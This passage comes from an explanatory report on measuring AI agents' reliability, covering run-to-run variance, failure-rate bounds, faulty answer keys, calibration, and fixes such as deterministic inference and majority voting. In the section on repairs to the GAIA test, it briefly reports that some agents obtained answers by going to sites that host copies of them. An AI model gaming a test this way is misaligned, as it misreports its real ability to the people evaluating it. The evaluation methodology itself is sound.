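With only one condition, the standard error can't fall below 4.5 points however many tasks the engineers add. The last design is best because every run uses a new task and the conditions also vary. Its results are harder to interpret, though, because no task appears under two conditions. If the engineers want to know which requests fail under a particular date format, they need variant families. They should count each family as one task when they calculate the standard error, since its members share much of their difficulty.

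These calculations treat the tested conditions as a sample of many possible ones. But if the shop's database uses only three date formats, the engineers can test all three and weight the results by how often each format occurs, so the choice of formats adds no uncertainty.

Nobody knows the variances in advance, so generalizability theory uses a first study to estimate them and a second to choose the design. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in which language models grade messages written by learners of English. The measure is a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the messages. One prompt and one model give a coefficient of 0.74. Five runs of that combination raise it only to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore set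 up the simulation to produce this pattern, so it shows how the method works but doesn't prove that extra runs always help least.

Four prompt wordings are too few for the first study. With four, Kishore's 95% range for the variance between wordings runs from 0.016 to 0.996, so the second stage could lead to almost any recommendation. Kishore suggests using six to ten.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents (a model in a particular scaffold). For rankings of the models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.10. For ranking models on varied work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks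 instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

A company that will use one agent can therefore worry less about scaffolds than someone who wants to know which model is best in general. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset, so their estimates of the scaffolds' effects are rough. They also had few repeated runs, so they couldn't separate random variation between runs from differences in how well a given model and scaffold suit a given task.

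### What only repeated runs can show

Running each task once gives the most precise average but can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same tasks from one whose results vary between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests that a language model grades, where noise can't be measured from a single run.

Two runs per task are enough to separate run variance from the variance between tasks. The share of tasks on which the two runs disagree is, on average, twice the run variance. If the refund agent's runs disagree on 18% of tasks, its run variance is 0.09, and subtracting this from the total variance of 0.21 leaves 0.12 between tasks. With 500 tasks run twice, the standard error is 1.7 points for the 18% and 1.8 points for the average, so this design is a reasonable compromise for a team limited to 1,000 runs.

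Finding out which tasks are unstable takes more runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so the passes in a single run would have included both dependable successes and lucky ones. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, and a minority of tasks accounted for most of the variance within tasks.

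The success rate on a single task is even harder to measure. If the true rate is 70%, ten runs give a standard error of 14 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84 runs. A company would rarely do this for every task, but it might for a task the agent will repeat thousands of times.

On some tasks, runs vary much more. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four research tasks, including predicting which stretches of DNA switch genes on. Among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and 46.1% from differences between configurations. If two of these configurations were compared using a single run each, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect chance.

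### Comparing two agents

Comparing two agents on the same tasks takes fewer runs than comparing them on different tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on ThinkingBox, with 20 runs per task. On 104 travel tasks, its average score rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. They report a gain of 9.3 points, with a standard error of only 1.1.

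That last figure is about what variation between runs alone would produce, so it seems to describe the gain on these 104 tasks, not on travel tasks in general. The training helped on 62 tasks and hurt on 24, so a different set of tasks might have shown a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

Detecting small differences takes a lot of testing, even on fixed tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from the KTH study of coding agents, in which scores varied by several points between identical rounds. Detecting a two-point gain takes about nine rounds of the 500 tasks, and a one-point gain takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds needed because the standard error falls only with the square root of that number.

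### Failures too rare to observe

When an agent succeeds in every run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't prove that the agent will never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a test with no failures becomes unlikely.

If the failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on f, which is close to

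3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, the shop needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 in total, and it should plan for that in advance. An engineer who keeps testing until the numbers look good will sometimes pass an agent that isn't good enough.

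An agent must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, while one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance.

The bound depends heavily on the runs being independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are ten runs of each of 300 requests, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a request. The repeats then add nothing, and the bound for the wider population is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. In less extreme cases, a rough guide to the equivalent number of independent runs is

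total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × r)

where r is the between-task variance as a share of the total. For the agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, r was 0.78. With that value, 3,000 runs of 300 tasks are worth about 370 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.8%. Rare failures may cluster more or less than ordinary ones, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Runs can also all miss the same failure, even when every task is different. If 2% of real orders have a numeric date that the agent always misreads, 3,000 successful runs on orders with the month spelled out will not reveal the problem.

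Some industries demand much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years if one system ran continuously.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone whose only evidence is that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require observing about a billion failure-free hours first. They also considered other evidence, such as the record of similar products, backup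 versions written by separate teams, and mathematical proof, and concluded that none of it could make up for so large a shortage of testing. In their view, engineers should design systems so that safety does not depend on software being more reliable than anyone can confirm.

Agents have one advantage here, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. A τ-bench run cost $0.61 in 2024. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $1,800, and 300,000 runs, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in 100,000, would cost about $183,000. Finding 300,000 varied and realistic requests with known correct answers would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

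The evidence also goes out of date. Littlewood and Strigini were mostly concerned with programs that stay the same between releases, whereas a model provider may update an agent's model at any time. After an update, the earlier clean runs are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks attach an expiry date to every claim about an agent and list the changes that would void it sooner, such as a new model, a new tool or wider access to accounts.

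### Wrong answer keys

The calculations so far assume that the test grades results correctly. If 5% of the tasks have wrong answer keys that reject correct results, a perfect agent will score 95%, and adding tasks or runs will only make that estimate more precise.

The airline tasks in τ-bench are an extreme case. According to the *Benchmark* page on HAL, Princeton's public tracker of agents' scores, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, one fewer than Kirgis and colleagues counted in their log review. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) give examples from both halves of τ-bench in *SABER*. In one online shop task, the answer key requires the agent to exchange a product for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version. In one airline task, the key requires the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the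 customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do. The researchers corrected both sets of tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified.

The faults changed the scores a great deal. Among the 13 agents on Princeton's HAL tracker, the highest score was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. If every faulty task had been impossible to pass, no agent could have scored above 52% on the full set. The agent that scored 58.8% must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks, about a third of them. Some of those passes may have been wrong answers that happened to match mistakes in the answer key.

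Removing bad tasks also makes the test smaller. The top agent's published accuracy and outcome consistency imply a standard error of nearly 6 points for its accuracy on airline tasks in general. The 95% range is therefore roughly 72% to 94%, which includes the scores of the next four agents.

When models reach about 95% on a test, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, including one that mentions ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They also removed 352 of 600 questions from a set about pictures.

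On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answers, but the rest were real. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, did not answer that it was the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Even so, a test with uncorrected errors can't distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that never fails.

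The cleaned tests, which Vendrow and colleagues call platinum benchmarks, can still contain errors, because nobody checked a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the key. Tests of agents that operate computers also contain grading errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked a sample of failed runs on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% should not have counted as failures. In one of those runs, the grading program rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. If the same share applied to an agent that scores 80%, its corrected score would be about 83%, or lower if the program also passed some bad runs.

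When failures are rare, engineers can check each one by hand and find any good runs the grading program wrongly rejected. This check won't reveal bad runs that the program accepted. If it accepts one bad run in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 runs with no recorded failures is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The engineers can only know how often the program accepts bad runs if they plant some among the good ones and count how many it catches.

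### Setting the required failure rate

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard definition of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity. Suppose the shop will accept an average loss of ten cents per run from each kind of error. The highest acceptable rate for an error is then ten cents divided by its cost, and the bound for clean tests gives the number of runs needed to show that the rate is no higher than that.

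| Error | Cost | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a valid refund | $20 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Paying the wrong customer | $500 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Deleting the order database | $500,000 | 0.00002% | 15 million |

The costs are invented, but they show why a single reliability target for the whole agent makes little sense. The shop can test for the first error in an afternoon and for the second with some effort. It can't realistically test for the third, so it should deny the agent permission to delete the database and test that the restriction works.

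Even an average loss can hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still get a good average. Hsu and colleagues likewise want minimum safety requirements that an agent must meet however well it does its ordinary work. A small shop might not survive losing its database even once, which would make its average loss over many years irrelevant.

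An agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person checks its decisions before they take effect. Hsu and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, partly by who takes over when the agent can't continue. At the lowest level, the agent can only read or suggest. In the middle, it might fill in a loan application but wait for a person to approve each change to the records. At the highest level, it acts without approval inside fixed limits, as when a bank's software declines a suspicious card payment within milliseconds. Nobody can check that decision in time, so the agent's own failure rate has to be low enough and the limits tight enough.

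If a member of staff catches 90% of wrongly declined refunds, the agent could make ten times as many such errors and the same number would reach customers. The agent's acceptable error rate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and 60 runs without such an error would be enough to show that the agent meets it. A person doesn't have to check every step. In the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues examined, only about one step in six changed anything, such as a booking or a payment.

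The 90% also needs evidence. People who have approved hundreds of correct decisions in a row may stop reading them, and Hsu and colleagues would reject a claim of human oversight if the logs showed that staff approved everything by reflex. The errors reviewers miss are also likely to be the plausible ones, such as a refusal that cites the right policy and the wrong date. The shop can plant wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many its staff catch. If they catch all 30 planted errors, the same bound applies to them as to the agent, so they could still be missing up to 10% of wrong decisions.

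## Whether more capable agents are more consistent

If the shop gives its refund agent a newer model, the agent will probably get more requests right. It is less certain that the agent will also decide the same request the same way every time. An agent that is always right is also consistent, but one that goes from getting 60% of requests right to 80% could become either more or less consistent.

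### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues studied this question with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on the 165 research questions in GAIA, which require web browsing, code and files, and the 26 valid airline tasks in τ-bench. They used one scaffold for each benchmark and set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it.

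In their protocol, each agent attempts each task five times, and then again with paraphrases, tool faults and changed formats. After each run, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded. GPT-4o also checks the logs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended questions give agents more ways to fail.

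The group publishes its scores in Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered only these 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not include Anthropic's later Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, or the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

The final results reflect repairs to the GAIA test. The correct answer to each question had been in a file that the agent could open, and some agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the sites. Agents had also failed every question with a spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing, and the researchers fixed this too.

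### Consistency across repeated runs

Outcome consistency, the Princeton score for how often an agent's runs of a task agree, depends partly on accuracy. If an agent's accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². An agent that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that is right 90% of the time must score at least 0.64, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. The minimum also rises as accuracy falls below 50%, so an agent that is right only 10% of the time must score at least 0.64 too.

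The table gives GAIA results for seven of the models, from Princeton's HAL and its *Provider*. The last column adjusts for accuracy by showing how far each score is along the range from its minimum to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Minimum at that accuracy | Position between minimum and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 53% |
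| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 76% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest model in the study, ties with Gemini 3.5 Flash on outcome consistency because it fails nearly every question on nearly every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Their explanation may be right, but Haiku's score is poor evidence for it.

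GPT-5.5 answers almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency is only 0.02 higher. Gemini's outcome consistency rose by 0.10 from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but most of that rise disappears in the last column. By this measure, newer models are slightly more consistent than their accuracy requires. The difference between companies is much larger. GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA than a Gemini model released a year earlier.

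The τ-bench results are too few to show much. The tracker's current figures for the 26 tasks match three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol. For example, 79.5% accuracy for GPT-5.5 is 62 of 78 runs, and no whole number of runs out of 130 gives that percentage. Three runs of a task can only agree or split two to one, so the number of tasks with mixed results can be calculated from the scores. There were five in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, six in its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and seven in its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A difference of one task in 26 could easily be chance.

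On GAIA, newer models vary their sequences of actions at least as much as older ones. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, consistency in the types of action fell from 0.87 to 0.81, and consistency in their order fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, consistency in type fell from 0.77 to 0.71, and consistency in order from 0.54 to 0.53. On τ-bench, where fewer sequences of actions lead to a correct result, GPT-5.5 was more consistent than GPT-5.2 on both measures.

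Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs of a task. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average, so an agent that always uses the same amount scores 1. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA means its resource use typically varies by about half its average, while its 0.84 on τ-bench corresponds to about 17%. A company that budgets for an open-ended task from a single run could badly misjudge what it will need.

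Rabanser and colleagues also compared GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. If agents nearly always solved easy tasks and nearly always failed hard ones, consistency would be lowest on medium tasks. On harder tasks, most models' resource use became less predictable, and Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions.

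### Robustness to changed conditions

Most of the 15 models score close to 1 for handling tool faults and changed formats, though the faults were mild. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where it kept only 62% of its accuracy when tools failed, while GPT-5.5 kept all of its own.

Differences between the models are clearer when the tasks are paraphrased. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy, GPT-5.2 kept 73% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. Gemini improved from 82% with 2.5 Pro to 86% with 3.1 Pro. These results are probably the study's clearest case of reliability rising with capability. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can send an agent on a different search.

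### Knowing when it will fail

An inconsistent agent can still be useful if it can tell which of its results are likely to be wrong. Suppose the refund agent is right on 800 of 1,000 requests. It is confident in 700 of its decisions, 14 of which are wrong, and unsure about the other 300, 186 of which are wrong. If the shop acts on the 700 and has staff decide the rest, customers get 14 wrong decisions from the agent instead of 200, plus any mistakes the staff make. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, about 140 of the 700 would be wrong.

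This use depends on discrimination, the probability that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The refund agent's discrimination would be 0.89 if ties count as half, higher than any model's on the tracker for either benchmark.

Calibration, by contrast, measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. To calculate it, Rabanser and colleagues group the runs by confidence, average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, and subtract that average from 1. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every run and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check.

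| Model | Calibration, GAIA | Discrimination, GAIA | Calibration, τ-bench | Discrimination, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The newer models in both families are better calibrated. Some of that improvement would come from higher accuracy alone, because an agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 90%. Discrimination fell in the Gemini models on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5's discrimination rose on τ-bench, which is encouraging, but the model failed only 16 runs there, too few to rule out chance.

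Faulty answer keys also distort calibration scores, because a confident agent that answers correctly looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 sound ones.

The Princeton agents rate their confidence only after finishing. That is early enough if a person approves the refund before the shop pays it. If the agent has already sent the money, a low rating can only prompt someone to try to get it back. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because users of commercial models generally can't see the models' internal probabilities.

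### Whether reliability is separate from capability

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as how often agents fail and reliability as the nature of those failures. They think poor reliability will limit the use of agents unless developers work on it directly. They chose their measures before running the experiments so that this expectation wouldn't influence the choice.

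Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so their reliability needs to be studied separately from their capability. One objection is that reliability follows from capability, since an agent that is always right is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current ones are far from perfect and that researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones.

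The arithmetic supports this reply, within limits. If an agent's accuracy is a, two runs can disagree on at most 2a(1 − a) of tasks, on average. That limit is 32% of tasks at 80% accuracy, about 10% at 95%, and 2% at 99%. Lower accuracy leaves much more room for inconsistency. In ThinkingBox, for example, Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra had almost equal averages, but Kimi-K3 was far more erratic.

At some level of accuracy, consistency no longer matters separately. Rabanser and colleagues put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. Where errors are minor and reversible, 99% might be enough.

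The Princeton data give less support to the claim that reliability is separate from accuracy. The overall reliability score is the average of scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 models in Princeton HAL, its correlation with accuracy is 0.92. For the individual scores, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

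Predictability follows accuracy so closely partly because the researchers measure it with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claims 90% confidence scores 0.43 at 30% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence is no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. That increase alone would raise its overall reliability by 0.13. The highest and lowest of the 15 overall scores differ by 0.18, and about three quarters of that difference comes from predictability.

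The score for repeated runs better supports the claim. Consistency rises with accuracy much less closely, and some of that rise follows automatically from having fewer failures.

### The composite score and its narrow base

Saying that reliability "lags" accuracy compares scores on two different scales. Claude 3 Haiku has an average accuracy of 16.7% but an overall reliability of 0.69, partly because most agents easily handle the mild faults and format changes. Reliability therefore has less room to rise. Between Haiku and the model with the highest reliability, the gap to a perfect score shrank by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. By this measure, reliability still improves more slowly, but the difference looks much smaller than it does on a chart with both scores on one axis.

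Rabanser and colleagues note that even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this forecast, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

The overall ranking also depends on giving the components equal weight. GPT-5.5 has the sixth-highest overall score of the 15, but it ties with Claude 3 Haiku for eleventh place on consistency. A bank that has to audit its agent's work might care mostly about consistency, while a shop whose staff review every refund might care more about discrimination, which the overall score includes only through the Brier score.

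A composite score can also rise with little change in consistency. Princeton HAL describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors, although its overall score is 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the increase comes from robustness, while consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. Consistency also varies greatly between benchmarks for the same model. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent*, compared with 0.61 on GAIA.

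Two benchmarks with one scaffold each provide limited evidence about agents in general. The scaffold alone can more than double a model's score. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33.3% of tasks with the HAL Generalist scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. With Claude Code it solved 77.8%, or 95.5% after Princeton HAL corrected the grading by hand. All the GAIA results in the reliability study come from the HAL Generalist scaffold. A better scaffold might raise both consistency and accuracy, or only accuracy, and the study can't show which. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

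### Bias and variance in agents' errors

Statisticians often split a system's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and has a success rate of p on a task. Its average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, which splits as follows:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is bias and the second is variance. For the refund agent that approves the lamp refund in 60% of runs, the error of 0.40 is 0.16 bias plus 0.24 variance. For the version that always declines, the error is 1 and all of it is bias.

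Over a whole test, the share of error that comes from variance is the chance that another run of the same task would succeed after one has failed. With three runs per task, one can estimate it by dividing the number of tasks with mixed results by the number of failed runs. The table gives these estimates for τ-bench.

| Model | Accuracy | Failed runs (of 78) | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Share of error from variance |
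|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 62 | 7 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 31 | 6 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 14 | 6 | 43% |

Stronger models failed far less often, but they passed some attempts and failed others on nearly as many tasks as weaker models did. A second attempt would therefore avoid a larger share of their errors. The counts are small, so the ranking of the top few models means little.

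On a single task, the share equals p, so it rises whenever the agent improves. The rising share is therefore not a sign that capable agents are becoming more erratic. GPT-5.5 had a larger share of variance than GPT-5.2 but had mixed results on fewer tasks. For anyone choosing between the two, the amount of variance matters more than its share.

Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the same split to language models and agents, and calls the share of error from variance "incoherence". Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or even worse. This fits the Princeton finding that scale alone doesn't bring consistency, though incoherence, as a share of error, can be misread in the same way.

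*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024) is often cited for the view that progress can make models less dependable. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger and more heavily trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. That is a failure to signal uncertainty rather than inconsistency between runs. The models were chatbots several generations behind current agents, and the better calibration of recent models in the Princeton study suggests that developers have made progress on this problem.

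### Evidence from late 2026

ThinkingBox covers some of the models that the Princeton tracker lacks, and it measures consistency much more precisely because it uses many more tasks and runs. The table shows how often each model's 20 runs gave mixed results.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 66% | 9% |
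| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 71% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 25% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 32% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 80% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are much more consistent than most of the others, so these results don't fit a general plateau in consistency. The results also don't support the idea that consistency follows from accuracy. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.4 but has mixed results on far fewer tasks, and Kimi-K3 is 20 points more accurate than Kimi-K2.6 but just as inconsistent.

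GPT-6 Astra is steadier than GPT-5.4 partly because it fails more tasks every time. It never solved 29% of the tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. But it also solved nearly twice as many tasks without a failure in 20 runs. A business that can check results easily and try again might still get more from GPT-5.4.

Leading models are now almost accurate enough on simple questions to guarantee that their answers are consistent. Given GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy in Humanity's First Exam, two runs could have disagreed on at most 4% of questions, but they disagreed on well under 1%.

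## Ways to make an agent more consistent

Developers can try to make an agent more consistent by using a more accurate model, but this does not always work. They can also remove the randomness from the software that runs the model, take a vote among several runs, check each result and retry the failures, or train the model further. All of these can raise pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, but not all of them give customers more correct decisions.

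### Deterministic inference

Inference, the process by which a model produces its output, is deterministic if identical inputs always give identical outputs. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough to achieve this, because rounding errors vary with the load on the server. Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the load, though the model usually runs more slowly. If they also fix the seed of the random number generator, the agent can keep its normal temperature and still draw the same tokens every time.

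The refund agent approves the lamp refund in 60% of its runs. With deterministic inference, it would either always approve this exact request or always decline it. If all the shop's requests were like this one, the agent would get about 60% of them right every time and the rest wrong every time. Its pass^5 would rise from 7.8% to 60%, the same as its pass@1, but customers would get as many wrong decisions as before. Trying again would no longer help, because the agent would make the same decision.

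The agent would also not handle changed conditions any better. If a customer writes "broken" instead of "cracked", the input changes, so the decision may change too. If each rewording worked like a new run, the chance of getting all five wordings of a request right would still be 7.8%, even though an engineer who tested only one wording would see perfect consistency.

When a model's output barely varies between runs, the share of tasks it solves every time is close to its average success rate. Li and colleagues ran several models five times on each of 164 short programming tasks from HumanEval+. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same program all five times on 122 of them, perhaps because of its settings, which the researchers had not confirmed. It succeeded in 94.2% of runs and solved 93.9% of tasks all five times. GPT-5.4 succeeded in almost as many runs, 93.9%, but solved only 88.4% of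 tasks all five times.

But an agent can get consistent results without writing identical text. GPT-6 Astra wrote five identical programs on at most 16 tasks, yet it solved 94.5% of tasks every time, and its average success rate was 94.8%. Repetition on short tasks also doesn't carry over to longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed results on 42% of the tasks in ThinkingBox. ThinkingBox's simulated customer phrases its replies differently in each run, so even a deterministic agent would receive different inputs.

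Deterministic inference is most useful for finding faults. If engineers have also recorded the tools' outputs and the customer's replies, they can replay a failed run exactly and see where it went wrong.

### Majority voting

The shop could instead run the agent five times on each request and follow the majority. If each run has a 70% chance of being right and the runs are independent, the chance of five, four or three correct votes is

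0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.84

If each run has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives a 32% chance that the majority vote is right. Voting makes the more likely decision even more likely, so it helps on requests the agent usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

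Voting can therefore make an agent more consistent but less accurate. The mixed agent succeeds in 90% of runs on half the tasks and 30% on the other half. With five votes, these rates become 99% and 16%. Its pass^5 rises from 30% to 48%, but its pass@1 falls from 60% to 58%.

Voting helps less when runs share a cause of error. Suppose the agent is wrong 30% of the time, and two thirds of its errors come from something that misleads every run, such as an ambiguous sentence in the policy. The majority of five runs is then right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if the errors were independent, and adding more runs can't raise the rate above 80%. Real agents repeat many errors across runs. GPT-6 Astra failed 29% of ThinkingBox's tasks in all 20 runs, so a vote among those runs would have failed on those tasks too.

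Taking a vote among five runs also costs about five times as much as one run. The shop must wait until the vote is over before taking any action, because all five runs can read the order record but only one may pay the refund. The runs must also be able to differ, since a deterministic agent given the same input would vote the same way five times.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier research had found that leading models almost always fail beyond five or six disks when asked for the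 whole solution at once.

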